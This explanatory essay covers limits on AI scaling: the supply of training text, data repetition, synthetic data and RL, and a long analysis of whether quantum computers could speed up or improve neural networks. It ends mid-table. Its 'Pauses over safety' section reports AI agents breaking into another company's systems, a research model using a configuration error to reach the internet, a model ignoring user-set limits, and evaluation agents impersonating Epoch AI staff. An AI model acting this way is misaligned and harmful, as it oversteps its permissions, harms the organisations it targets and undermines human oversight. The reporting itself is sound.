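The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. At the usual ratio of four tokens to three words, that is about 670 trillion tokens now and 1,000 trillion in 2030. Much of this text is too low in quality or too repetitive to be useful. Images, video and audio might triple the supply of data, but most of their content does little to help a model learn to write or reason.

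At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so the formula C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 0.3D² and the tokens needed grow with the square root of the computation. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, which is 55 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 and more than the indexed web contained in 2024. Developers who train smaller networks for longer, as Meta did, would need even more. Data may therefore run short well before the top of the study's very wide range.

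Developers can train on the same text several times, but each pass teaches the network less. On the first pass, the easiest way to predict a passage is to use general patterns. After many passes, the network can do better by memorising the passage, which doesn't help with new text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) and fitted a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text is worth:

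D′ = U + 15.4U(1 − e^(−R/15.4))

Training on the same text four times is as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much text, so the repeats are almost as good as new text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.6 times the original text and forty to only 15.2 times, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times. A developer with 220 trillion good tokens could therefore get the equivalent of about 820 trillion from four passes.

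Better training could stretch the supply of data further. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues limited themselves to 200 million tokens but put no limit on computation. With the standard recipe, making the network larger and repeating the data eventually made its predictions on new text worse. They fixed this by increasing weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so discourages memorisation. The best setting was 30 times the usual one. They then trained several networks separately and averaged their predictions. They estimated that, with unlimited computation, the combined method could match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. A single network an eighth of the group's size, trained to imitate the group, kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

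If the 5.17-fold saving in data held for leading models, the same text would support about 27 times as much computation, because usable computation grows with the square of the data. But Llama 3's dataset is 75,000 times larger than the one in this experiment, and 5.17 is a limit that the team extrapolated from its runs. The result is good evidence that standard methods waste data when computation is plentiful, but much weaker evidence of how large the saving would be for a leading model.

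### What synthetic data and RL can replace

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for training. It works best where a program can check it, as with mathematics and code, or where the model rewrites reliable sources. Without a check, a model trained on the text also learns the mistakes of the model that wrote it, and rare facts tend to disappear because models write them less often. Sevilla and colleagues thought synthetic data could substantially increase the supply of training data but called this speculation.

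An RL environment is a task with a way to score attempts, such as a broken program and the tests it should pass. It gives a model practice that human text doesn't contain. If a developer has 10,000 tasks and a model makes 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens at each, the model writes 100 billion tokens. RL can therefore use a lot of computation without new human text. But those ten million attempts yield at most one bit of information each, far too little to replace the wide range of facts that a network learns in pretraining. *Slowdown After 2028* also reports signs that RL for reasoning mostly brings out abilities the pretrained network already had. If so, a shortage of text would eventually limit RL as well.

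### Pauses over safety

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over safety incidents, even though they had the chips to continue. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI then stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer while it looked for evidence of safety in smaller runs. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

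A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's account. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within the limits users set. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

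The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. At fivefold yearly growth, training computation increases by only about 12 percent in that time, and the actual loss was smaller because the first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. A short pause also delays training only once, whereas the effect of slower growth in spending compounds every year.

Delaying the largest run until smaller ones look safe could matter more, because nobody knows in advance how long that will take. This condition may also become harder to meet as models get better at finding flaws in the systems that contain them. In October the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according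 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In another incident that month, agents in an outside company's safety evaluation tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data.

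## Whether quantum computers could speed up neural networks

If chips, electricity and text become harder to supply, a machine that could train the same network in far fewer steps would be valuable. Quantum computers need fewer steps for several of the calculations involved. But Gundlach and colleagues, who surveyed the quantum algorithms for these calculations in 2025, concluded that expected hardware improvements won't be enough for quantum computers to matter much to deep learning in the next decade or two. They found that slow hardware cancels the smaller speedups, that many of the algorithms depend on a kind of memory that is still underdeveloped, and that the largest speedups apply only in special cases.

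### What a dollar buys

The team's slowdown of 10¹³ is the ratio of the operations a dollar buys on an H100 GPU to those it buys on a quantum computer. A 27-qubit IBM machine rents for $1.60 a second. If it performs two million operations a second and error correction slows it a hundredfold, a dollar buys about 10⁴ reliable operations, or 10⁵ if the machine works on several qubits at once. An H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour and performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a dollar buys about 10¹⁸.

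This estimate is rough, and some of its simplifications favour the quantum computer. A machine with 27 qubits can't encode even one well-protected qubit, so a machine that could run these algorithms would cost far more to rent. The comparison also treats one quantum gate, which acts on two or three qubits, as equal to a GPU's 16-bit multiplication, which takes 256 one-bit multiplications when done by long multiplication. But today's rental prices are for experimental machines and could fall a long way.

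### Searching for better settings

Developers choose settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers by training several networks and comparing their losses. Grover's algorithm could in principle search N settings with about √N evaluations. It takes a quantum circuit that can evaluate any setting and returns one good setting, or the best one in a later version.

For this search, Gundlach's team lowers the threshold for a quadratic speedup from the usual 10²⁶ items to 10²⁴ without explaining why. A slowdown of 10¹² would give the lower threshold, and the team's model lets the slowdown change as hardware improves, so the team is probably assuming a future machine. The difference hardly matters, because the largest search the team knows of tried several hundred settings, far below either threshold. For 400 settings, Grover's algorithm would need about 20 evaluations instead of 400.

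Each evaluation would also be extremely slow, because the quantum computer would have to carry out a whole training run in superposition. An H100 could train a tiny network that needs 10¹⁵ operations in about a second. At 10⁵ reliable operations a second, a quantum computer would need over 300 years for one evaluation.

The search must meet three other conditions to be useful. A setting must give the same loss every time, because Grover's algorithm easily fails when the evaluations contain random errors. The training data must be reduced to a small representative sample, or loading it will cancel much of the speedup. The quantum search must also beat classical methods that use the results of earlier trials to choose the next one.

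Quantum computers might also help with reinforcement learning, where a program often has to pick the best of many actions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the quantum version would be worth using only with more than 10²⁰ actions to choose from. A Go player has at most 361 moves per turn, and a language model chooses each token from roughly 100,000.

The team sees some hope in networks whose weights can take only two values, because the number of combinations is enormous. But Grover's algorithm only halves the exponent, so searching the 2²⁰⁰ combinations of 200 such weights would still take about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, steps. Ordinary training avoids this problem by following the slope of the error instead of trying combinations.

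### Multiplying matrices

Matrix multiplication is a more natural target because it takes up most of a neural network's computing time. It combines two tables of N rows and N columns into a third of the same size. Each of the third table's N² entries combines a row of the first table with a column of the second, which takes N multiplications, so the whole calculation takes N³. Strassen's algorithm, a faster classical method, takes about N^2.8. Other classical methods take fewer steps in theory but are never used in practice.

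A quantum computer can encode a row and a column as two quantum states and estimate how much they overlap. Estimating the overlap to within ε takes about 1/ε steps, almost regardless of the row's length, so multiplying two N×N tables takes about N²/ε steps. The answer is approximate, and the tables must already be in quantum random access memory (QRAM), a proposed device that would let a quantum computer read stored data in superposition.

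The break-even calculation is

N³ = 10¹³ × N²/ε, so N = 10¹³/ε

Even if we ignore ε, the tables would need 10¹³ rows for the quantum computer to break even, while the largest Llama 3 model has tables about 16,384 wide. At the break-even size, the product would have 10²⁶ entries, and at 20,000 reliable operations a second the quantum computer would need more than 10,000 times the age of the universe to calculate them.

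The result for attention is similar. If each token draws on at most k others, a quantum algorithm can reduce the number of steps by a factor of about √(N/k), where N is now the number of tokens. For a text of a million tokens, the reduction is at most a factor of 1,000.

### Which improvement would change the verdict

The table shows the effect of removing one part of the slowdown at a time. The last column shows an exponential speedup that replaces N steps with log₂ N. All figures count one operation per step and assume perfect data loading, and the matrix column ignores ε.

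| What improves | Slowdown that remains | Search: break-even number of items | Time for that quantum search | Matrix multiplication: break-even width | Exponential speedup: break-even number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10¹³ | 10²⁶ | 16 years | 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Error correction costs nothing | 10¹¹ | 10²² | 14 hours | 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Gates become 1,000 times faster | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | 8 minutes | 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
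| Quantum computers match a GPU's parallelism per dollar | 10⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 5 seconds | 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁶ |

Parallelism makes by far the largest difference to a quantum computer's slowdown relative to a GPU, but matching the GPU's parallelism still wouldn't be enough for the largest Llama 3 model. For tables 16,384 wide, the slowdown would have to fall by a factor of about 600 million, or 60 billion if the answers had to be accurate to 1 percent. A quantum search of 400 settings would save time only if the slowdown fell below a factor of 20.

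The parallelism row also overstates the quantum advantage for search. If 100 quantum computers divide a list among them, each searches a hundredth of the items but needs a tenth of the steps that one would need for the whole list. The search therefore finishes only 10 times faster, whereas dividing it among 100 classical computers would make it 100 times faster than on one.

Better circuits would also help. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had designed a circuit that cut the resources needed for the most demanding step of an optimization algorithm by a factor of about 12, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026). If the same reduction applied to a whole Grover search, the threshold would fall by a factor of 144, from 10²⁶ to about 7 × 10²³.

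Gundlach's team varied its assumptions and found that faster growth in the number of qubits made little difference, because running time is the tighter limit for many of these algorithms. Faster gates mattered more, but quantum matrix multiplication still almost always became worthwhile only after 2050. The forecast covers superconducting machines. Photonic machines, which use light, might have faster gates, but their other overheads are less well known.

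Exponential speedups look more promising, because removing the overhead of error correction would bring the break-even threshold below the 10¹³ tokens in a modern dataset. One candidate is clustering, which developers use to find duplicates and choose training data. The team treats clustering as taking N steps on a classical computer and log N on a quantum one, but the step counts it cites give the quantum computer a smaller advantage. To sort n items, each described by d numbers, into k clusters, the classical method takes about ndk steps per round and the quantum one, q-means, takes about k²d + k^2.5. When d is large, q-means takes fewer steps by a factor of about n/k. With 1,000 clusters and today's slowdown, it would break even at 10¹⁶ items. Developers usually cluster whole documents, and they have far fewer documents than tokens. Q-means also needs QRAM and data that fall into clear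 groups.

### Solving equations without seeing the solution

Many proposals for large speedups use the HHL algorithm, named after Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd, who published it in 2009. It deals with linear equations, written Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers, b is a list of known results and x is the list of unknowns. For n unknowns, its step count grows with log n, while that of a good classical method grows with n.

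For example, let A have the rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), and let b be (1, 0). Multiplying by A doubles the list (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. These lists are eigenvectors of A, meaning that A only scales them. Since b is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), we can solve Ax = b by dividing the first part by 2 and the second by 1. That gives a quarter of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so x is (0.75, −0.25).

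HHL does the same with amplitudes. It starts with a quantum state whose amplitudes are proportional to b and uses interference to find how much A stretches each part of b. It then shrinks each part's amplitude accordingly and erases the record of the stretches. The shrinking step sometimes fails, and then the algorithm has to start again.

The result is a qubit with amplitudes of about 0.95 and −0.32, which are in the same proportion as 0.75 and −0.25. Measuring it gives 0 in 90 percent of runs and 1 in the rest. Repeated runs show that the first number is three times the second in magnitude, but not the minus sign or the overall scale. Finding those takes different measurements and more runs.

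With a million unknowns, HHL can store the solution x in 20 qubits, but each measurement returns only one position out of a million. Estimating every entry of x would take at least a million runs, which would remove the speedup HHL was meant to provide. The algorithm is therefore useful only for finding a summary of the solution, such as how much of its total weight lies in one group of entries.

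Gundlach and colleagues list further conditions, most of them from a 2015 article by Aaronson. The computer must prepare the state for b quickly. Each row of A must contain few nonzero numbers, but most networks have dense weight tables, which don't meet this condition. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest, must stay small because the number of steps grows with it. It is 2 in the example, but a ratio of a million would make the algorithm take at least a million times as many steps.

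### Getting the data in

Reading a dataset into a quantum computer item by item would take long enough to remove an exponential speedup. Quantum random access memory (QRAM) is supposed to avoid this. The best-known design, the bucket brigade, is a tree of switches with the data at the ends of its branches. For eight items it has seven switches in three layers, and each bit of an item's address determines whether one layer sends the request left or right. If the address is in superposition, the request travels along several branches at once and returns with the matching data in superposition.

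Storing a trillion items would take about a trillion switches in 40 layers. A lookup is fast because it activates only about 40 switches along each route. But all trillion switches must preserve fragile quantum states, so error correction would have to cover the idle ones too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that this would cancel the design's advantage.

Without error correction, a Grover search of a trillion items would need switches that fail no more than about once in 40 million uses, because it makes about a million lookups, each passing through 40 layers. Current quantum gates fail about once in every 100 to 1,000 uses. HHL and many machine-learning algorithms tolerate much higher error rates than Grover search, and the team considers those rates feasible.

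Citing a 2023 survey by Samuel Jaques and Arthur Rattew, the team suggests that QRAM might limit some algorithms to about 2⁴⁰ (1.1 trillion) items. At today's slowdown, even an algorithm with an exponential speedup would need about 450 times that many items to break even. The slowdown would have to fall by a factor of about 360 before any dataset could be both large enough to benefit and small enough to load. Quantum oracle sketching, a recent technique, is meant to avoid this limit by processing data as they arrive instead of storing them in QRAM.

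### Classical algorithms that caught up

Fast loading can also help classical algorithms. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products from a large table of customers' preferences. Its step count grew only with the logarithm of the table's size. This appeared to be an exponential speedup until 2018, when Ewin Tang found a classical algorithm whose step count also grew with the logarithm.

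Tang gave the classical computer an equivalent way to access the data. Suppose a customer's preferences for two products are 3 and 4. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes in that proportion gives the first product with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. A classical program can choose with the same probabilities if it stores the squares, 9 and 16, and their total. For a larger table, it can store the totals in a tree and reach an entry in a few steps. A modest random sample of rows and columns chosen this way is enough to make good recommendations if the table has low rank, meaning that a few underlying tastes explain most of the preferences.

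Other researchers soon applied the idea to linear equations, so HHL has an exponential advantage only when A doesn't have low rank. This is a serious restriction for machine learning, where low rank is often what makes data easy to learn from. But the number of steps the classical algorithms need grows as a high power of the rank. If the power were six, a rank of 100 would mean 10¹² steps. A quantum computer could still need far fewer steps, though its advantage would no longer be exponential in the size of the data.

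### Proposals to train whole networks

In 2024 Junyu Liu and colleagues proposed a quantum method for training a network with n parameters in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log n. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the method requires that each unit have only a few connections, that the learning rate be small, and that the training process be dissipative, which roughly means that small disturbances die out. Developers could meet the first condition by removing most of a network's connections, but a unit in the largest Llama 3 model has about 16,384 connections. Reading the finished parameters of a dense network out of the quantum computer would also cancel the speedup.

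A 2019 proposal by Jonathan Allcock and colleagues has fewer conditions but a smaller speedup. It takes about (TM)^1.5 × N steps, where TM is the total number of training examples processed and N is the number of units. The classical method takes TM × E steps, where E is the number of connections. The quantum method therefore takes fewer steps only if the number of connections per unit is greater than √(TM). Meta's 15 trillion tokens make about 1.9 billion passages of 8,000 tokens, and the square root of that is about 43,000. With 16,384 connections per unit, the quantum method would take more steps than the classical one, even without accounting for slower quantum hardware.

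In 2021, Alexander Zlokapa, Hartmut Neven and Seth Lloyd proposed another method, for very wide and deep networks. Such networks behave almost like a set of linear equations with one unknown per training example, and HHL can solve those equations. Zlokapa's team checked that a standard collection of handwritten digits meets HHL's conditions, but Gundlach's team doubts that machine-learning problems in general would. The method also produces the answers a trained network would give, not the trained weights, so nobody could run the trained network on a GPU.

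HHL might also make Newton's method practical. Ordinary training uses only the slope of the error. Newton's method also uses the error's curvature, so it usually needs fewer rounds. For N parameters, the curvature is a table of N² numbers, which is about 5 × 10²³ for DeepSeek V3. A quantum computer might solve the resulting equations quickly, but reading data in and out still takes about N steps per round. Each round would take no fewer steps than a round of ordinary training, so any gain would have to come from needing fewer rounds.

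D-Wave, which makes quantum annealers, promoted a more limited kind of quantum-assisted training in 2025. It suits Boltzmann machines, networks of two-valued units that learn a probability distribution. Each training step needs random samples from the network's current distribution, which a classical program can be slow to generate. An annealer produces samples through a physical process, which helps if the samples follow the right distribution, the network fits the chip's wiring, and the annealer, including all its overhead, is faster than the best classical sampler. Transformers calculate the probability of the next token directly, so their pretraining has no slow sampling step to replace. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data on annealers to include them in the forecast.

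### A proof about unstructured inputs

In 2008 Aaronson suggested a way to prove that large quantum speedups need special structure, such as the hidden period in Shor's algorithm, and the idea became known as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. In November 2026 David Turturean, of the start-up Physical Superintelligence, published a proof of the conjecture, which the company's AI research system had found.

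The conjecture concerns how many times an algorithm reads its input. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) compares the input to a row of closed boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1. A classical computer opens one box at a time, while a quantum computer can query several in superposition.

Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries and then answers yes or no. Its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, with degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in this probability when the bit flips. The conjecture is that if the degree is low and the probability varies noticeably from one input to another, at least one bit has a noticeable influence.

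The average of 100 random bits shows why this is plausible. Flipping one bit changes the average by 0.01, so each bit's influence is only 0.0001. But the average also varies little. It is between 0.4 and 0.6 about 95 percent of the time, so a classical computer could guess 0.5 without reading any of the bits. In *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, Turturean (2026) shows that every low-degree polynomial with values between 0 and 1 has a similar limit. If the polynomial has variance v and degree d, some bit has an influence of at least (v/d)⁷.

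A classical computer can use this to imitate the quantum algorithm. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes the value into the polynomial, and repeats the process until the remaining polynomial is almost constant. That constant is its estimate of the probability of a yes. To be within ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs, it needs at most

(4T)⁸ × ε⁻¹⁴ × δ⁻⁸

reads. For ten quantum queries, with ε and δ both 0.1, this is about 7 × 10³⁴, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical simulation. It shows that the classical number of reads grows as a fixed power of T and not exponentially. Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, reduced the power to six for yes-or-no problems. That still leaves room for quadratic and quartic speedups.

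### How researchers checked it

There was good reason to be cautious, because Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had posted a proof of the same conjecture, *Quantum speedups need structure*, in November 2019 and withdrawn it less than a month later. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson writes that he had worked through the argument and thought it was great before the mathematician Paata Ivanishvili found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma.

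Turturean's system ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, which searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones and tested them. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, citing TechCrunch, identifies the model as Fable 5.2. This time a computer program checked the logic. Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, accepted the main theorem and its restatement in the form Aaronson and Ambainis had used. Infobae reports that people still had to confirm that the statement in Lean matched the published conjecture, and that Lean had not checked the text of the paper. The work had not been peer reviewed as of 7 November.

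Specialists soon provided more evidence. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, simplified the argument but obtained weaker bounds. They used Anthropic's public models but took no payment from Anthropic or Turturean's company. Huffstutler's group had worked on the problem for four months with help from ChatGPT but was missing one ingredient. The group found it in Turturean's paper and re-proved the part it needed from scratch. UA.News reports that Aaronson didn't fully understand the proof but considered it correct. Given the Lean check and these two write-ups, another failure like the one in 2019 seems very unlikely.

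### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions about most inputs when every string of bits is equally likely. Shor's algorithm is unaffected, because inputs with a hidden period are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. The theorem doesn't extend to problems that ask for a longer answer. Blanc and colleagues cite one, by Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry, in which a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer queries, or reads of the input, even though the input is random. The theorem also concerns only the number of queries, not the time an algorithm spends processing what it has read. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says the theorem rules out a class of speedups that most experts didn't expect to exist, and that it won't change how anyone builds quantum computers.

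Text, images and trained weights are far from random, so the theorem doesn't rule out an exponential speedup for neural networks. But the patterns in text, such as grammar, facts and habits of style, are full of exceptions, unlike the exact period that Shor's algorithm needs. Anyone who proposes such a speedup has to name a pattern in real data or networks that quantum interference can exploit and classical sampling can't. HHL's conditions are one attempt to describe such a pattern. So far, the best evidence that a real dataset meets them comes from handwritten digits, which ordinary computers already recognise easily.

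## Whether quantum computers could learn better from ordinary data

Besides speeding up today's neural networks, a quantum computer could help AI by running models on qubits. Such models might find patterns that classical models miss, or learn the same patterns with far less memory. Researchers have tested for years whether they find new patterns, with poor results. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, April 2026) supports the memory advantage with a proof.

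### Quantum neural networks

A quantum neural network is a quantum circuit whose gates have adjustable angles. The input sets some of the angles, and the rest are parameters that a classical computer adjusts during training. In the simplest case, a gate turns one qubit by an angle θ, and measuring the qubit gives 1 with probability sin²(θ/2). This probability is 25 percent at 60 degrees and 50 percent at 90. If the right answer is 1, training should increase θ.

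To find the slope for one angle, the computer runs the circuit at two settings of that angle and compares the average results. Each run returns only a random 0 or 1, so a good average takes many runs, and halving its error takes four times as many. With this method, a circuit with a billion angles would need two billion averages for every training step. A classical network gets the slopes for all its parameters from one backward pass.

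For many circuits, the slopes also shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Suppose a circuit has n qubits, each with its own angle, and the loss depends on the chance that all of them read 0. At a random angle, a qubit reads 0 half the time on average, so the chance that they all do averages 1/2ⁿ, or about one in a trillion for 40 qubits. Turning one angle barely changes a number that small, so the loss looks flat nearly everywhere and training has no direction to follow. Researchers call this a barren plateau. Jarrod McClean and colleagues described the problem for random circuits in 2018, and later work showed that hardware noise can also cause it. Zhao and colleagues add that these circuits can have exponentially many bad local minima, which are poor settings that no small change improves.

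An easy fix for the toy circuit is to use a loss that counts how many qubits read 0. Each angle then has a clear effect on its own qubit, and the plateau disappears. But a laptop can calculate this loss one qubit at a time, so the quantum computer isn't needed.

In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023), Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued that something similar happens in much more complicated circuits. They found that the known ways of provably avoiding plateaus confine the calculation to a small part of the 2ⁿ-dimensional space of quantum states. A classical computer can often simulate the calculation there, sometimes using initial measurements from a quantum computer. This is a pattern across known cases, not a theorem about all circuits. A circuit that starts from well-chosen angles might train successfully without a provable guarantee against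 plateaus, but its designers would have to show that by experiment.

### Benchmarks against classical models

In the best-known comparison, from 2024, Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld of the quantum-computing company Xanadu tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 small datasets. Ordinary classical models generally did better. The quantum models often performed as well or better with their entanglement removed, which suggests that their quantum features weren't contributing much.

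Results were similar in July 2026, when *Quantum vs. Classical Machine Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven quantum models with classical counterparts of restricted size. Five pairs had to tell horizontal bars from vertical stripes in noisy images of 4 × 4 pixels. The other two were trained by reinforcement learning to change six bits from 0 to 1, one at a time. The classical model had the higher accuracy or win rate in every pair. The table leaves out one of the two pairs of support vector machines, which are classifiers that look for a boundary between two groups.

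| Type of model | Quantum score | Classical score | Quantum training time, as a multiple of classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic neural network | 95.0% | 98.1% | 22 |
| Support vector machine | 90.6% | 95.6% | 11 |
| Convolutional network | 81.9% | 82.5% | 20 |
| LSTM | 77.5% | 85.0% | 31 |
| Policy gradient (wins) | 88% | 100% | 346 |
| Q-learning (wins) | 94% | 100% | 180 |

The training times show little about quantum hardware, because the team simulated every quantum circuit on a classical computer. The scores are also imprecise. They come from a single random seed, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of 160 images, in which case the two convolutional networks differ by one image.

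Yu and colleagues still see promise in two results. The quantum convolutional network had higher precision, meaning that more of the images it flagged were correct. By the same arithmetic, it raised 7 false alarms and missed 22 images, while the classical network raised 12 and missed 16. A classical model can also raise fewer false alarms and miss more images if its threshold for flagging an image is raised. On a measure that covers every threshold, the classical network scored higher.

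The second result is that the quantum Q-learning model won 94 percent of its games with 66 parameters, while its classical counterpart used 422. A perfect strategy is to flip any bit that is still 0, and a single classical layer with six inputs and six outputs can represent it with 42 parameters, fewer than either model used.

Not all benchmark results agree. *Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (2026) reports that quantum models beat classical ones at recognising handwritten digits, by margins that grew with the size of the data. But ordinary convolutional networks have long recognised more than 99 percent of these digits, so a wide margin probably means the classical models in the comparison were weak. All these tests are tiny and can't rule out an advantage that appears only with hundreds of reliable qubits, but the quantum models people have been able to test show no sign of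 one.

### An advantage with 30 to 40 noisy qubits

*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) reports a clear quantum advantage in simulations of 30 to 40 qubits with realistic errors. The data are quantum states, so the result doesn't show an advantage on ordinary data.

Each state stores 2ⁿ plus or minus signs in the amplitudes of n qubits, and a hidden rule pairs up the positions. With two qubits, the rule might pair 00 with 11 and 01 with 10. Given a new state, the learner has to name any one pair and say whether its two signs match. A quantum learner that has worked out the rule from training examples can make the paired amplitudes interfere and, without noise, get a right answer from one copy of the state. A learner that has to measure before it knows the rule gets very little information about any particular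 pair. At one measurement per microsecond, it could need months or years of data to do as well.

Noise leaves the quantum learner with a weak signal. By the team's formula, with 30 qubits and a 10 percent relaxation error on each, it would answer correctly only about 60 percent of the time, even with a perfect measuring circuit. The team also extrapolated its results for larger qubit counts from simulations of the measuring circuit with at most 22 qubits. Danaci and colleagues call the task "contrived" and chose it because theorists had already proved an advantage for it. Their paper strengthens the case for learning from quantum data, as in Huang's experiment on Google's Sycamore chip. It applies to text or images only if someone can efficiently turn ordinary data into such quantum states.

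### Turning a stream of data into a quantum query

Zhao's team proposes a method for this called quantum oracle sketching. The team's seven members work at the California Institute of Technology, Google Quantum AI, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Oratomic. Two of them, Alexander Zlokapa and Hartmut Neven, also wrote the 2021 proposal for training very wide networks.

Many quantum algorithms need to query a whole table of N entries, each 0 or 1, in superposition. A query reverses the sign of the amplitude for every entry that contains a 1. QRAM would make queries possible by storing the table. Oracle sketching stores only the quantum state and builds each query from individual entries as they arrive in random order.

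An amplitude can point in any direction, like the hand of a clock, and turning it by 180 degrees reverses its sign. Each time an entry containing a 1 arrives, the computer turns that entry's amplitude by a small angle and then discards the sample. With 4 entries and 400 samples, each entry should appear about 100 times, so each turn should be 1.8 degrees. By the end, the amplitude of an entry containing a 1 has turned close to 180 degrees, while that of an entry containing a 0 hasn't moved.

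The total won't be exactly 180 degrees, because some entries appear more often than others. In this example, the count typically varies by about 9, which puts the angle off by about 16 degrees. With 100 times as many samples, the angle is off by 1.6 degrees. Overshoots and undershoots partly cancel, so the remaining error depends on the square of how far the angle is off. It therefore falls by a factor of 100, the same factor by which the number of samples grew. This means one query with error ε takes about N/ε samples.

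This result was not obvious, because random rotations usually disturb one another. The error then falls so slowly that a single query takes about N² samples, or 10¹⁸ for a billion entries, which would destroy any advantage. Here each rotation affects only its own entry, so the errors don't build up across the table.

An algorithm normally makes several queries, and each one needs fresh samples. If it makes Q queries and can tolerate a total error of ε, each query may have an error of only ε/Q. The total is

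M ≈ Q × N/(ε/Q) = NQ²/ε

where M is the number of samples. Take a billion entries, ten queries and a total error of 0.1. Each query may have an error of 0.01, so it takes 10¹¹ samples, and all ten take 10¹². These figures leave out constant factors. Zhao's team proved that no method of building queries from samples can do fundamentally better.

The computer can then run an algorithm similar to HHL on the sketched queries. To read out the result, the team developed a version of classical shadows that keeps the plus and minus signs. The resulting records form a small classical model that can make any number of predictions if each input has few nonzero entries.

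### Why a small classical machine fails

The proof of an advantage also has to show that a classical computer with little memory can't do the same job. Let Q_C be the number of entries that a classical algorithm would have to look up to find the answer, and let S be the machine's memory in bits. The team constructs a stream that scatters each useful piece of information across blocks of N noisy samples. To recover a piece, the machine has to carry something from one block to the next, and it can carry at most S bits. A stream of M samples has about M/N boundaries between blocks, so the machine recovers at most about S × M/N bits. That must be at least Q_C, which gives

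MS ≥ Ω(NQ_C)

where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". If the classical machine sees only as many samples as the quantum one, and ε stays fixed, its memory must be at least about Q_C/Q².

This ratio shows which quantum algorithms can save memory. Grover's search takes about √N queries where a classical search takes N, so the ratio is N/(√N)², or 1, and the bound gives no advantage. Zhao's team uses Forrelation, the problem of determining whether one list of signs is closely related to the Fourier transform of another. In one version, a quantum computer needs a fixed number of queries, while a classical one needs nearly N.

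Earlier quantum memory advantages held under narrower conditions. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) describes a standard example in which a machine receives the n bits of a hidden string, followed by claims about whether particular pairs of bits match. The claims are either all true or all false. If the bits come first, a classical machine has to store about √n of them to have a good chance of checking a claim, while a quantum machine needs a number of qubits proportional to log n. If the bits and claims arrive in random order, the classical machine can instead store an early claim and wait for its two bits. Zhao's bound holds even when the data are sampled at random and the classical machine has unlimited time between samples. It also doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

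The team also considers data that keep changing while the underlying rule stays the same, as when reviewers start using different words to express the same opinions. On such data, a classical machine without enough memory needs more samples than the quantum one, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of N.

The theorems cover three tasks: solving linear equations, sorting items into two classes with a linear rule, and dimension reduction, which summarises many measurements with a few numbers. The data must be sparse and satisfy conditions like those for HHL. Zhao's team proves that these tasks are hard for small classical machines by showing how to express Forrelation as, for example, a classification problem. Some datasets are therefore too hard for any small classical machine, but only experiments can address whether film reviews are among them.

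### How much memory is at stake

The table extends the worked example to larger datasets, with ten queries, a total error of 0.1, and Q_C set to a tenth of N for illustration. The running time is based on two million operations a second, the speed Choi and his co-authors gave for existing quantum hardware, with one operation per sample and no error correction.

| Entries in the table | Qubits to label them | Samples needed | Time to process them | Classical memory the bound requires | Memory to store the whole table |
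|---|---|---|---|---|---|
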